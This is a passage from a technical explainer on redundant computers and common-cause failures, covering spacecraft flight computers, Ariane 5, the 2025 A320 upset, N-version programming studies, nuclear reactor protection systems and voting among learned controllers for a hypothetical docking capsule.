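NASA says the backup will take over if all the flight computers fail, and can complete a re-entry or an engine burn by itself. At other times, it will keep the crew safe until the main system recovers, so a switch to the backup can be temporary, whereas on the Shuttle it was permanent. NASA does not specify in its description whether the takeover is automatic or requires a command, but it does say the crew can fly the spacecraft manually at any time.

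Manual control could be important if a software error made both processors in the first module calculate the same wrong command. The module would not go silent, and the spacecraft would carry out the command without comparing it with the other modules' commands. NASA's condition for a takeover would not be met, because the main computers would not all have failed. The crew or the ground would probably have to notice that the spacecraft was behaving wrongly and intervene.

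The same problem would affect learned controllers in the imaginary docking capsule. Engineers could put separately trained networks on a priority list without having to make their outputs match, as long as the two processors in each module ran the same network. But the first network on the list would fly the capsule alone. If glare caused it to calculate the wrong command, the other networks could not correct it, even if they had all calculated the right one.

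Orion's crew returned safely in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but this is weak evidence that the backup works, because according to TechRadar it has never faced an actual emergency. Redundant computers also don't address other risks. Victor Glover, the mission's pilot, noted that the heat shield and parachutes had no fault tolerance.

### Dragon's ordinary parts

Dragon also uses pairs of computers that check each other. In Aviation Week's *Dragon's "Radiation-Tolerant" Design*, John Muratore, then SpaceX's director of vehicle certification, says the cargo ship that flew to the International Space Station in 2012 had three main units with two computers in each. Near the station, safety rules required at least two units to vote on critical actions, so Dragon could lose one unit and still comply.

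Dragon did lose one unit on that flight. Radiation apparently caused an error in the unit, its two computers disagreed, and it rebooted. SpaceX could have brought it back into step by copying the memory of the two working units, a procedure it had practised many times on the ground. But it would first have had to explain the procedure to all the station's international partners, which limited the value of having fast recovery software. According to Muratore, NASA asked whether Dragon could simply leave as it was, and SpaceX agreed. The ship flew on with two units, which met the rule but left it no spare near the station.

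SpaceX chose ordinary computer parts over versions hardened against radiation. Hardened parts are harder to obtain and upgrade, and they support fewer programming tools, whereas ordinary ones let SpaceX use Linux and hire from a large pool of programmers. Muratore says these advantages mattered more than cost. SpaceX kept more than 40 flight computers on desks in its offices for engineers to work with. To check that the design could cope with radiation, it exposed complete units to increasing doses until they failed. Orion's designers instead used a hardened version of a processor that first appeared in 2002.

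Muratore thought it very unlikely that one particle could hit all three units. That is reasonable for radiation, but a software error they shared could still stop them all. If all three did stop, for either reason, separate input and output units, each with three processing strings of its own, could still accept commands from the station or the ground. Muratore was defending his own company's design. It was for short cargo flights in low orbit, so the crewed version of Dragon may work differently.

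The table compares the three spacecraft.

| | Space Shuttle, during launch and landing | Orion | Cargo Dragon, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Computers exchange timing codes and compare summaries of their commands | Two processors in each module compare results | Two computers in each unit compare results |
| **Selection** | Actuators add the forces from four channels | First working module on a priority list | Working units vote on critical actions |
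| **Backup** | Separately written program on a fifth computer of the same type | Separately written program on a different type of computer | Direct commands to the input and output units |
| **Who may switch** | Crew only, with no way back to the main computers | Backup takes over if all four modules fail, but NASA does not specify whether this needs a command; crew can fly manually at any time | Station or ground can send direct commands |

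## What happens when every copy has the same flaw?

The two-out-of-three vote has a failure probability of 0.0003 only if the three channels fail independently. Engineers can use simple models to estimate how much of the protection remains when the channels share a flaw.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model divides a channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β of them have a common cause and hit all the channels at once, while the rest hit one channel at a time. If a channel fails with probability p, the common-cause part is βp and the independent part is (1 − β)p. A two-out-of-three vote fails if the common cause occurs or if at least two channels fail separately. For small probabilities, the total is roughly

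P ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.00024, or about 0.0012, which is about four times the figure for independent channels. Only one in ten channel failures has a common cause, but those failures account for about four-fifths of this probability.

Adding computers barely reduces the failure probability. With five channels, it takes three separate failures to defeat the vote, and the second term becomes about 10[(1 − β)p]³, or 0.000007. The common-cause term is still 0.001, so the total falls only from 0.0012 to 0.0010. If the channels were independent, going from three to five would reduce the failure probability about thirtyfold, from 0.0003 to 0.00001. No number of copies can bring the total below βp. Keeping three channels and halving β lowers the total to about 0.0008, which reduces it more than adding two computers does.

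Engineers can estimate β for valves or circuit boards from records of similar equipment, but a new program has no such record. If every channel runs the same program, β is 1 for an error in that program, and voting gives no more protection against it than a single computer would.

### Ariane 5's first flight

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, was launched on 4 June 1996. It flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. It is the first common-cause failure listed in *Common-Cause Failure Mitigation Practices and Knowledge Gaps* (Wood, Pullum and colleagues, 2012), a survey for the US Department of Energy.

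According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it immediately if the first failed.

Both units had to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a shorter format. According to BTW Media, the conversion was from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The standby unit ran the same program on the same motion and had already stopped, so the main computer had no working unit to switch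 to. The engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions and the rocket turned abruptly. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) explains that this broke the electrical links between the boosters and the central stage, which correctly triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, but they protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The calculation also had no use in flight. It was part of a routine that aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running briefly after lift-off so that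 a late hold in the countdown would not force the team to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the extra running time.

The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of designing only for random hardware failures. When the cause is a design error, as it was here, the rule switches off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the Board therefore recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. The risk is that a computer may act on a believable but wrong value, like the lander's false altitude. But a rocket in flight with no other source of attitude data is probably better off with a rough estimate than with none.

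A realistic ground test would have exposed the error. The engineers simulated the whole flight many times, but they used software models instead of the real inertial units. A separately written program in the standby unit might have saved the rocket, though a second team working from the same specification would also have lacked the Ariane 5 trajectory to check its assumptions.

### The A320 upset of October 2025

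On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces US National Transportation Safety Board records. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds. A preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the event probably occurred during a switchover between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

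On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that ELACs running software version L104 were vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares". Regulators ordered the airlines to replace or modify those computers before the next flight. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The remedy was to return to the previous version, L103+.

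The official findings are narrower than Airbus's explanation. The NTSB's preliminary account, from January 2026, records that Airbus had identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA, the European regulator, replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July 2026. Neither document mentions radiation. EASA still calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The NTSB's investigation was still open in August 2026.

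The evidence for radiation is indirect. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a particle flipping a bit. This conclusion could be wrong if Airbus failed to test a possible cause. SIDC adds that no burst of solar protons was in progress that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than a solar flare.

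It is also unclear why a software update would make a computer more sensitive to radiation. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that the hardware may have differed between versions, or that the new program may have acted on stored state that a flipped bit could change. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, notes that voting should normally mask such an upset. He says he is guessing, but he suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection in software. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, he and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect and restore a damaged copy.

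If Airbus is right about the radiation, the accident combined a random fault in one computer with a design flaw shared by thousands. The beta-factor model handles this combination badly, because an engineer would normally count a flipped bit as an independent failure, yet a flaw in the shared software can leave every copy unprotected against it.

### Writing the program more than once

Engineers can try to avoid shared flaws by building the channels in different ways, an approach called design diversity. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system votes on their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost, about N times that of one program, long confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started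 to experiment with the technique. Its benefit depends on whether separately written programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The experimenters accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

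The experimenters then ran all 27 students' programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on only about 126 inputs.

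About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This method is mathematically sound, but a computer's rounding makes it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification, and students at both universities contributed to the coincident failures.

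Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs with a vote, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Anyone who calculated the system's safety by assuming independent failures would therefore have greatly overestimated it.

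Knight and Leveson's reply, written about 1990, answered objections from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students. The critics argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that stricter development rules would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the procedures of earlier UCLA experiments, and that their programs failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also said no controlled experiment had shown that stricter rules reduced coincident failures.

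The critics also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which 82 faults were found before acceptance and only one pair was identical. However, counting identical faults does not test independence. In the 27 programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA study reported no failure rates, so nobody could calculate how often its programs failed together. Its specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

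Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failed programs make the same error. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the spacecraft can safely coast without that output.

The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA team that included one of them, John Kelly. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, David Eckhardt and colleagues tested 20 programs from four universities. According to the reply, they ran 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. Both experiments are limited because students wrote the programs and each experiment covered one fairly small task. In *An Experimental Evaluation on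 Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from one specification. For each input x, let the difficulty θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. The average of θ over all the inputs that occur in use is the failure probability of a randomly chosen program:

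p = E[θ]

Two teams that work separately each have a probability θ(x) of failing on a particular input x, so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only p². The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two separately written programs fail together more often than p² predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

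Suppose that separate teams write programs to steer the capsule by camera. A low sun affects one picture in ten, and each program misreads an affected picture with probability 0.1, independently of the others. No program misreads any other picture. A single program then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Two programs both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent across all pictures. This is because one program's failure means that the picture is affected by low sun, so the probability that another program also fails is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Three programs with a majority vote fail with probability 0.1 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.0028, compared with 0.0003 for independent channels.

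More versions do help in this example, because most programs read even the difficult pictures correctly. Five programs with a majority vote would fail with probability 0.0009. But adding versions makes the system worse on pictures that most programs misread. If 90 per cent of programs fail on a picture, a majority vote among three fails 97 per cent of the time, and a vote among five fails 99 per cent.

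The same formula can be applied to the experiment with 27 programs. Based on the published counts, two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate is about 0.5 in a million, so under this model nearly all the shared failures came from some inputs being harder than others.

### Using methods with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller considered two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). If one team uses each method, then

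P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two programs can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently, which is impossible in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Suppose method A steers by camera and method B by laser rangefinder. For each method, one situation in ten is difficult. Each fails in a tenth of its difficult situations and never fails otherwise, so p is 0.01 for both. The chance that both fail at once depends on how much their difficult situations overlap.

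| Situations difficult for both methods | Probability that both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (complete overlap) | 0.001 | +0.0009 |
| 5 per cent | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 1 per cent (overlap by chance) | 0.0001 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −0.0001 |

The model also supports mixing methods when they are about equally good. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is never greater than the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair, with one program built by each method, is therefore at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still be worse than an all-A pair if B is much worse than A.

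Measuring these difficulties would require building many programs by each method, but a spacecraft project builds two or three at most. Engineers therefore have to judge from the physics and the development process whether two methods are likely to fail in the same situations. Using different programmers is a weak reason to assume that they won't, since the Shuttle's main and backup programs gave the same wrong answer in a ground test. Using different sensors is a better reason, because glare that confuses a camera may not affect a laser. But if both programs rely on the same outdated drawing of the station, they can both steer the capsule towards a module that the drawing leaves out.

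## How do nuclear plants keep protection separate from control?

In 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for single causes that could defeat several redundant parts at once, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The industry guards against such causes by using different sensors and programs, and by separating control from protection. One system runs the reactor, while a separate protection system can only shut it down or start safety equipment.

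### Two systems with different jobs

The AP1000 is a pressurised-water reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, and it operates in China and the United States. Its fuel heats water that high pressure keeps liquid, and this water boils a separate supply to make steam for the turbine. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so lowering the rods into the core reduces the power and raising them increases it.

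According to Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the control system moves the control rods to regulate power, keeps water levels within limits, and diverts surplus steam when the turbine suddenly needs less. The protection system compares measurements such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits, called setpoints. If a measurement passes its setpoint, the system trips the reactor, which means dropping all the rods at once. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a trip, so in an accident such as a loss of coolant, the AP1000's protection system also starts safety equipment.

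The protection system does not have to calculate how much power the reactor should produce, so it can be much simpler than the control system, and engineers can check it more thoroughly.

American regulations require designers to limit the connections between a plant's protection and control systems. They also require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the reaction, such as the accidental withdrawal of a control rod. Engineers therefore have to prove that the protection system acts in time when the control system is wrong, but not that the control system is always right. This proof is easier if they know the worst that the control system can do. The arrangement could allow a learned controller in the control system, as long as the protection system does not depend on it.

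Data links can undermine the separation. According to GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), the main protection system in the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor, normally sends data to less critical computers over one-way links and receives none back. Recalibrating the neutron detectors is an exception because it requires data from a less critical computer. While that link is open, the part of the protection system using it counts as out of service. The control and protection systems still share some neutron detectors, because the company's analysis indicates that sharing them improves safety.

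### From four sensors to falling rods

The protection system in an AP1000 reactor has four divisions, which are separate sets of equipment, each with its own channel for measuring coolant pressure. Each division compares its reading with the setpoint. If the reading is too high, the division goes into a "partial trip" and sends that status to the other three over isolated data links.

Each division then counts the reports. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, a division can call for a reactor trip if at least two of the four channels for the same variable are in partial trip. One high pressure reading and one low water level reading would not count as two votes. The division sends its trip signal to its own pair of circuit breakers, and the reactor trips when at least two divisions have sent one. Because of this second vote through the breakers, a division that counts wrongly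 cannot trip the reactor by itself.

The open breakers cut power to the rod drives, where electromagnetic coils hold the rods up. Without power, the coils release the rods, which fall into the core under their own weight. This takes no motor or further commands from a computer. A general loss of power to the drives also shuts the reactor down.

### Missed trips and false trips

A protection system can fail to act when it should, which is a missed trip, or act when nothing is wrong, which is a false trip. Requiring more channels to agree makes false trips rarer and missed trips more common. An M-out-of-N vote trips falsely if at least M channels mistakenly signal a trip at the same time. It misses a trip if at least N − M + 1 channels fail to signal one, because fewer than M channels remain.

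Suppose that each channel has a 0.01 probability of missing a real emergency and a 0.01 probability of wrongly calling for a trip when there is none, and that the channels fail independently. For a two-out-of-four vote, the probability of a missed trip is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

and the probability of a false trip is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

The table compares this with other rules.

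| Rule | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two-out-of-four | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

A one-out-of-two rule misses few emergencies, but it trips falsely twice as often as a single channel. Under a two-out-of-three rule, two channels must fail to cause either a missed trip or a false one. Adding a fourth channel while still requiring two votes makes missed trips about 75 times rarer and only doubles false trips. This tradeoff suits a reactor because a false trip mainly interrupts power generation and wears the equipment, while a missed trip could damage the core.

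False starts of other safety equipment can be more harmful. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts by mistake, and only partly, while control room displays show that it has started correctly. Operators may take longer to recognise and correct this than a complete failure to start. The NRC therefore tells its reviewers to consider false and partial actions as well as missed ones.

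### When a channel is out for maintenance

Technicians have to test and repair channels while the reactor is running. When they bypass one of four channels, they remove it from the vote, so two-out-of-four becomes two-out-of-three. The probability of a missed trip rises from 4 in a million to 300 in a million until they restore the channel.

The effect is greater with only three channels. The BWRX-300 has three divisions and normally needs two votes, so during a bypass both remaining divisions must agree. With the same channel probabilities, it would then miss about one trip in 50 instead of one in 3,400. If one division were bypassed 1 per cent of the time, the average probability of a missed trip would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0005. The cargo Dragon was in a similar position after it lost one of its three units near the space station.

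The technicians can also set the missing channel to vote permanently to trip. Either of the other two can then trip the reactor alone, so missed trips fall to one in 10,000 but false trips rise to one in 50. The BWRX-300 allows both methods. In most cases it also counts a failed sensor as a vote to trip, so an unexpected failure makes a shutdown more likely, while a planned bypass makes one less likely.

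GE Hitachi uses a mechanical switch with four positions, one for each division and one for normal operation, so nobody can bypass two divisions at once. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two reactors proposed in Texas, describes interlocks with a similar purpose.

### The rules on shared flaws

All these probabilities assume that the channels fail independently. If one in ten missed trips had a common cause, the beta-factor model would give the two-out-of-four system a missed-trip probability of about 0.001, or 250 times the calculated 0.000004.

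In older protection systems, which used analogue circuits, engineers could usually assume that common-cause failures would come from processes such as corrosion, which are slow enough for inspectors to find. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains that this assumption no longer holds once the system contains software.

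The NRC's current position on digital systems has four parts:

- The applicant must assess whether the plant can cope with common-cause failures in the proposed system, in as much depth as the risk warrants.
- The applicant must analyse each such failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk calculation, or both.
- The applicant must show that each failure is reasonably prevented, that its effects are limited, or that it adds little risk. If the applicant cannot show this for a serious failure, the plant must have a diverse means of protection that is unlikely to share the flaw.
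- The control room must have independent displays and controls that let operators start the most important safety functions by hand, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

The version that the Commission approved in 1993 required a diverse means whenever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. The Commission relaxed this in 2023 by letting applicants argue that the risk is small enough. The older rule could make a plant add a complicated system to guard against an unlikely failure. But the NRC states that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, so a calculation that relies on a low probability needs good evidence from another source.

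An applicant can also rule out a hidden design error by testing, but only in a very simple device. The tests have to cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. The NRC accepts that most digital systems are too complex to test this thoroughly.

A neural network that reads camera images could not pass such a test. Even an eight-by-eight image in which each pixel is black or white has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, and checking a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. The NRC's guidance defines software broadly enough to include neural networks, so a network in a protection system would need another justification, most likely a diverse backup. The guidance also warns against diverse parts that share engineering tools whose failure could affect both, so two networks trained with the same software would be hard to defend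 as diverse.

### The AP1000's second protection system

A diverse actuation system is a backup that can shut down the reactor or start safety equipment if a common-cause failure disables the main protection system. The AP1000 reactor has one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) describes how it differs from the main system.

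The main system runs on microprocessors, while the backup uses field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. Different people design and build the backup, and it has its own sensors and power supplies. It also measures different things from the main system, and trips the reactor when the water is low in the steam generators or the pressuriser (the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure), or when the temperature is high in the pipes leaving the reactor. To trip the reactor, the main system opens breakers between the rod drives and the generators that power them, while the backup stops those generators from producing power.

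Measuring different variables is useful because separate teams can misunderstand the plant in the same way. The IAEA cites a study in which most potential common-cause failures in nuclear plants had causes other than software. Often the designers had not understood the plant's basic requirements, an error that can affect diverse systems too. The Ariane 5 team made the same kind of mistake. A backup that measures a different variable may still act when the first variable's setpoint is wrong.

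The backup has two automatic subsystems, and both must agree before it acts. If each has the same 0.01 error probabilities as before, the pair misses about one trip in 50. A miss matters only when the main system has also failed. If the main system fails from a common cause once in 1,000 emergencies and the backup is truly independent, both fail about once in 50,000. The backup adds only 0.0001 to the main system's 0.0006 probability of a false trip. If either subsystem could act alone, the backup would miss only one trip in 10,000, but it would cause more than 30 times as many false trips as the main system.

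Under the IAEA's reliability criteria, the backup can have a less strict target for missed trips than the main system, because the plant will rarely need it, but its target for false trips may have to be just as strict. The AP1000's backup therefore needs power to act, unlike the main system, so a power failure in the backup does not trip the reactor. The backup's setpoints also let the main system act first, which helps operators understand what is happening.

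A second system has drawbacks. The IAEA warns that diversity makes a plant more complicated, increases the risk of false actions and leads to longer operating procedures, in which people make more mistakes. It also reports that countries disagree on how much diversity is enough.

### Which command wins

In the AP1000, the main system and the backup can each cut power to the rods at a separate point, and neither can restore power that the other has cut, so they cannot give the rods conflicting orders. The BWRX-300 uses the same principle for the valves that release pressurised water to drive its rods into the core. The main protection system, the backup and a third system that acts earlier each have a switch in the circuit that keeps the valves shut. Any of them can break the circuit, and a failure in one cannot prevent the others from breaking it.

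A pump or valve that several systems operate needs a more explicit rule, called priority logic, for handling conflicting commands. Suppose the control system signals a cooling valve to close while the backup signals it to open. If opening is the safe action, the valve opens. In the US-APWR, a Japanese design, a command that carries out the safety function always has priority, whether it comes from the main protection system or the backup. A faulty main system therefore cannot block the backup by sending the opposite command. The AP1000 also limits its backup to moving equipment in the direction that starts the safety function.

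The priority logic could become a shared weakness because every command passes through it. The Flamanville 3 reactor in France uses simple relays for this logic, so its designers do not assume that a common-cause failure could disable it.

The rule is harder to write when no one action is always safe. The IAEA says designers must settle the priority between the two protection systems here too, and decide for each function whether a manual command overrides an automatic one. The BWRX-300's isolation condensers, for example, remove decay heat after a shutdown by turning steam back into water. Closing the valves to a leaking condenser stops the loss of coolant, but closing them to a working one removes cooling. If the electronics fail, these valves stay in position, and closing them requires power from two divisions. Most other protection outputs in this design go to their trip position when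 the system detects a fault in itself.

### A protection system for the capsule

Separation would suit the imaginary docking capsule. The learned controllers would steer, and a separate protection computer with its own laser rangefinder would check the range and closing speed against a table of limits. It could send readings to the controllers but would accept none from them. Suppose the limit at 10 metres is 10 centimetres a second, and glare causes the controllers to accelerate the capsule to 15. The protection computer would brake the capsule without having to interpret the camera image or find the cause of the controllers' mistake.

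It would protect the crew only against dangers that show up in its measurements. A capsule that approached slowly but slightly off-centre could damage the docking port without breaking either limit, so the table would also need limits on sideways position and angle. Engineers can add such limits only for dangers they have thought of, so they would still have a smaller version of the problem they had with the network.

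Spacecraft can also use diverse actuation, but they have less hardware for it. American rules require a reactor to have two independent means of controlling the reaction that work on different principles, only one of which uses control rods, whereas a capsule may have only one set of thrusters for braking. The IAEA notes that adding more control systems brings diminishing benefits if they all operate the same equipment. Two working protection computers could not slow such a capsule if its braking thrusters had run out of propellant.

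The capsule's crew would also have less time to react than plant operators do. In the US-APWR, the backup automatically starts the safety functions needed in the first ten minutes, and operators can start the rest by hand. Manual controls would still be valuable early in the capsule's approach, but a crew with less than a minute to react would need an automatic backup.

The most serious objection is that no single action reliably makes a spacecraft safer. Dropping the control rods almost always makes a running reactor safer, although the reactor still needs cooling. Closing a spacecraft's thruster valves protects a capsule far from the station but would cause a crash during a landing burn. A false trip during that burn would be as deadly as a missed one, so the two-out-of-four rule, which favors acting, would be wrong there.

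Designers could define a safe action for each phase of a flight, just as they choose a default for breaking a tie. Nuclear plants do something similar. Some of the BWRX-300's safety functions depend on the reactor's operating mode, and operators of the US-APWR can block its backup during start-up and cooldown. This approach works well for docking, where range and closing speed largely determine which action is safe.

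However, the protection system then has to determine the phase, and an error there could make every channel choose the wrong action at once. If it relied on the main computers and they wrongly reported that the capsule was still far away, it would close the valves when it should brake. It should therefore use its own rangefinder, preferably with a second kind of sensor as a check. The designers also have to set the range at which it switches from coasting to braking so that an ordinary measurement error near that range does no harm.

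Some phases also need an action that a simple trip cannot provide. Control rods stay at the bottom of the core once they have fallen, but a braking thruster has to shut off at the right moment. If a capsule is closing at 10 centimetres a second and the thruster slows it by 2 centimetres a second each second, the capsule stops after five seconds. If the thruster fires for another five seconds, the capsule will be backing away at 10 centimetres a second and still accelerating. The protection computer therefore has to measure the speed during braking and respond to it, which makes it a small controller as well as a switch.

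## Can several learned controllers outvote one another's mistakes?

Engineers can train several networks for the same task and combine their outputs by vote, an approach called N-version machine learning. In the imaginary capsule, two networks with correct outputs could then overrule one whose output was wrong because of glare, and the protection computer might never have to act. This works only if the networks tend to make errors at different times and the voting system can detect when their outputs agree.

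### Copies and variants

Three copies of one network protect the capsule against a hardware fault in one computer, but not against pictures that the network misreads. Giving each copy its own camera helps a little, because dirt on one lens spoils only one picture. However, a low sun can dazzle all the cameras at once.

To make the networks' mistakes differ, engineers can vary several things:

- The training data. Each network can learn from different pictures or a different simulator. If the station's new module is missing from all of them, though, every network will meet it for the first time in flight.
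- The architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations inside the network.
- The starting weights. Training adjusts numbers that begin as random values, so two networks with the same design and data still end up slightly different. This is the easiest change to make.
- The sensors. One network can use a camera and another a laser rangefinder.
- The training goal. Engineers can reward one network for saving propellant and another for keeping well clear of the station. The two will then often give different commands when both are right, which makes voting harder.

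deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, suggest going further and mixing neural networks with decision trees and rule-based programs. That may well produce more varied mistakes, but the simpler programs have to be good enough at the task to deserve a vote.

### Why commands are hard to vote on

Suppose a loose cable drifts into the capsule's path. One network steers left around it and another steers right. Either command would work, but their average steers the capsule straight into the cable.

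Giving the better network more weight only moves the average slightly toward that network's output. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, mention a 2018 scheme that combined three networks' steering angles for a car, weighting each network by its past errors. Such averaging is reasonable for following a lane, where all the good angles are close together, but dangerous when an obstacle lies between two good angles.

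A middle-value voter has a similar problem, because a thrust command has several components. Suppose the networks propose sideways and upward thrusts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The middle value is 0 in each direction, so the voter sends (0, 0), which no network proposed. If the capsule is already drifting towards the cable, firing no thrusters leaves it on a collision course.

Butler's argument for the middle value still holds for each component here, but it is reassuring only if the good values are close together. Two good controllers can give very different commands.

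The voter could instead pick the proposal with the smallest total distance to the others, so that the capsule at least carries out a complete command from one network. In this example the first two proposals tie at about 3.65, compared with 4.47 for the third. The voter then needs a tie-break, and unless that rule takes its last choice into account, it may send the capsule left at one step and right at the next.

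### Voting on estimates, actions or plans

Some of these difficulties disappear if the networks vote on something other than thrust.

Learned controllers could vote on state estimates, such as the position of the docking port. The port has one true position, so good estimates should be close together, and the middle value of each coordinate is then close to the truth. Angles need care because a plain average of 359 degrees and 1 degree is 180 degrees, the opposite direction. The voter can also compare the result with a rangefinder. However, the vote does not protect later steps, so whatever turns the agreed position into a thruster command needs its own safeguard or has to be a conventional program that engineers can check.

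The networks could also vote between a few actions, such as "continue", "hold" and "back away". deVadoss and Artzt recommend converting hard-to-compare outputs into a common set like this. This makes votes easy to count, but the labels can hide a serious disagreement. Two networks may both choose "continue" even though one estimates that the station is 20 metres away and the other estimates five.

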